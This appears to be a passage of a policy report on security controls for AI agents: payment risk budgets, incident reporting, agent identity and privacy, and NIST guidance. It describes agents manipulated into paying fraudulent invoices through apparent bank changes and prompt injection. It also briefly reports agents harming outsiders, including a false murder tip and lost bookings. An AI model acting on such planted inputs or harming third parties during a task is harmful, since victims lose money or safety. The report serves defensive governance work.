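On a normal day the agent might read 30 emails and make 10 payments, which uses 80 points. If three suppliers appear to have changed banks, paying the first two also uses 80 points, and the gateway holds the third payment. A limit on the amount paid might not catch these payments, because they could be small and go to different suppliers.

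But the first two payments go through, and both may be fraudulent. Somebody also has to choose the points, and the foundation's proposal to explore the idea is not evidence that anyone can choose them well. A risk budget is therefore best used as a second safeguard, after the check on account numbers.

The foundation also wants a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including blocked attempts and contained prompt injections. If the gateway refuses the payment to account 8820, the company loses nothing and may tell nobody. The fraudster can then send the same invoice to another of Northfield's customers, who could have been warned by a shared report. The format would have to protect confidential details, and companies would need a reason to report attacks that cost them nothing.

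Most of this still requires identifying each agent, and the foundation says its proposals depend on answers to underlying questions about agent identity. If five agents share a key, for instance, the gateway can't determine which agent's budget to reduce.

### Agents that belong to customers and other companies

The Digital Chamber agrees with NIST about existing standards but objects to the project's scope. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST's concept paper proposes work on agents in enterprise settings. Beaudet and Rufrano want NIST to also include consumer-facing and government agents, arguing that standards that leave out any of these groups "will produce gaps from day one".

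NIST has good reason to start with enterprises, because they have more control over their own agents than over their customers' agents. But a hotel that lets its own agent take bookings may soon receive requests from guests' agents, and a standard designed only for employees' agents could be hard to adapt later. NIST could reduce this risk by testing its example system with at least one outside agent, even if the first practice guide doesn't fully cover such agents.

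The OpenID Foundation is also worried about agents that cross company boundaries. It told NIST that most deployments rely on makeshift arrangements, such as manually maintained access lists and unsigned credentials, which may work on a small scale but fail across several organisations. The foundation wants a "trust fabric" that would verify credentials automatically, limit what each agent can do and trace its actions to an accountable party.

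Pursuing that goal reduces privacy. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents, and what identification means for the people the agents act for. Suppose a traveller's agent shows the same permanent identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer. By comparing records, the three could learn things about her that she never told any of them.

The assistant could use a different identifier for each website. Each site could still recognise the assistant on a return visit and block it if it misbehaved, but the sites could not easily combine their records. To connect a fraud at the airline with one at the pharmacy, an investigator would need help from whoever issued the identifiers. Designers have to decide who may make that connection and under what conditions, which is partly a legal question.

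The IETF is at an early stage with some of this. At its San Francisco meeting, it held a "birds of a feather" session on tracing how agents delegate and interact. The IETF uses these sessions to explore possible new areas of work. Companies will probably have to wait some time before they can buy products built to a standard.

### What happens to the people an agent harms

The October incident practices drew a different criticism. In an opinion article in December, Parnes argued that they leave victims "dangerously exposed".

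*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, does address victims, with "Coordinate with Affected Parties" among its ten practices. If Anthropic's staff had discovered the false murder tip quickly and followed that practice, the Philadelphia police would not have waited 81 days to hear about it.

But Parnes has a point about the document's purpose. The three agencies wrote it to help the frontier AI industry manage its own incidents, and the practices are voluntary, so an outsider can't use them to demand an explanation or compensation. It is also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The customer who lost a place on the gym waiting list was harmed by somebody's personal assistant in ordinary use, not during a test.

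Wallsten and Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of an incident in SP 800-61, its incident response guidelines, and FISMA, the federal information security law, don't fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. Most security teams watch for intruders. If a company's agent uses its own credentials to cancel a supplier's order by mistake, the team may not investigate, in which case nobody tells the supplier.

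NIST lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work. Until that update appears, a company could write its own rule requiring staff to notify any outsider whose money, data or booking an agent has changed without permission, whether or not an attacker was involved. The company should also give outsiders a way to report an agent, because a gym customer, for example, might notice a missing reservation before anyone else does.

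### Have organisations adopted the controls?

The evidence on adoption is limited and comes mainly from practitioners, who describe what they see but don't count it. They mostly report that products and standards are ahead of everyday practice.

NIST says many vendors are building registries, credentials and policy management for agents. It also says that zero trust is increasingly common but that just-in-time access is not yet used everywhere. The joint guidance relies on just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, but an organisation that has never set them up for its human administrators is unlikely to have them ready for agents.

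The OpenID Foundation's account of handmade access lists and unsigned credentials is more pessimistic. In its full submission (2026), it describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The foundation's members sell products to close that gap, but the US government has a similar problem. In August, PYMNTS reported that, according to an intelligence official, the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

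Partnership on AI, the logging company Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all told NIST that standards for monitoring agents are also underdeveloped. A company may therefore keep large logs and still be unable to match its payment records with a supplier's.

Adoption may be slow because the guidance is recent, rather than because the controls are impractical. Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the use of agents, so companies have a commercial reason to adopt better controls. But if some controls are still rare after products for them have been on sale for several years, the agencies should consider whether they are asking for too much.

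Better figures would help, but an overall percentage can hide the agents that most need separate identities. A company that gives 36 of its 40 agents their own certificates could truthfully report that 90% have separate identities, even if the other four share an old service account that can pay suppliers. A more useful survey would ask how many of the agents that can spend money or change records share a credential, and when the company last tested whether it could cut off one of those agents.
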